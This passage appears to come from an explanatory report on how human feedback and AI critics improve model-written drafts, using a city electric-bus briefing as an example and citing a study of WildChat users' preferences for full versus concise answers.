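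The same people produced both the written comments and the recordings, but the recordings were more useful. People may not notice or remember every hesitation and wrong turn, or may not think them worth writing down. The best feedback came from having a model turn people's recorded behaviour into comments. Nobody in these studies tried this with a long text, for example by recording where readers of the briefing stop, scroll back or search for the recommendation.

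### What only people can supply

A critic with the right documents can find many of the faults a human reviewer finds, such as the wrong savings figure in the briefing and perhaps the missing winter caveat. Human feedback on these faults is useful when the critic misses them, but the critic could get the same information from the documents.

Checking a response cannot reveal the reader's aims. With a payback period of ten years, someone has to decide whether the city would accept a shortfall of $24,000 per bus when the loan ends. That depends on how much the city values cleaner air and what else it wants to spend the money on. A critic can guess the answer, but only the people responsible can decide.

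Preferences also vary too much for a model to rely on the most common one. Jin and colleagues used a model to infer the preferences of 5,000 WildChat users from their conversations. About 50% seemed to prefer full, informative responses and 36% concise ones, while the rest showed no clear preference.

Reviewers can state many of their aims and preferences before the model writes. A critic can then check the draft against them, much as the informed critics in the *Seq@K* experiments checked responses against the grading criteria. Feedback from using the draft has to come later, because the office can't know that the recommendation is hard to find until someone tries to find it.
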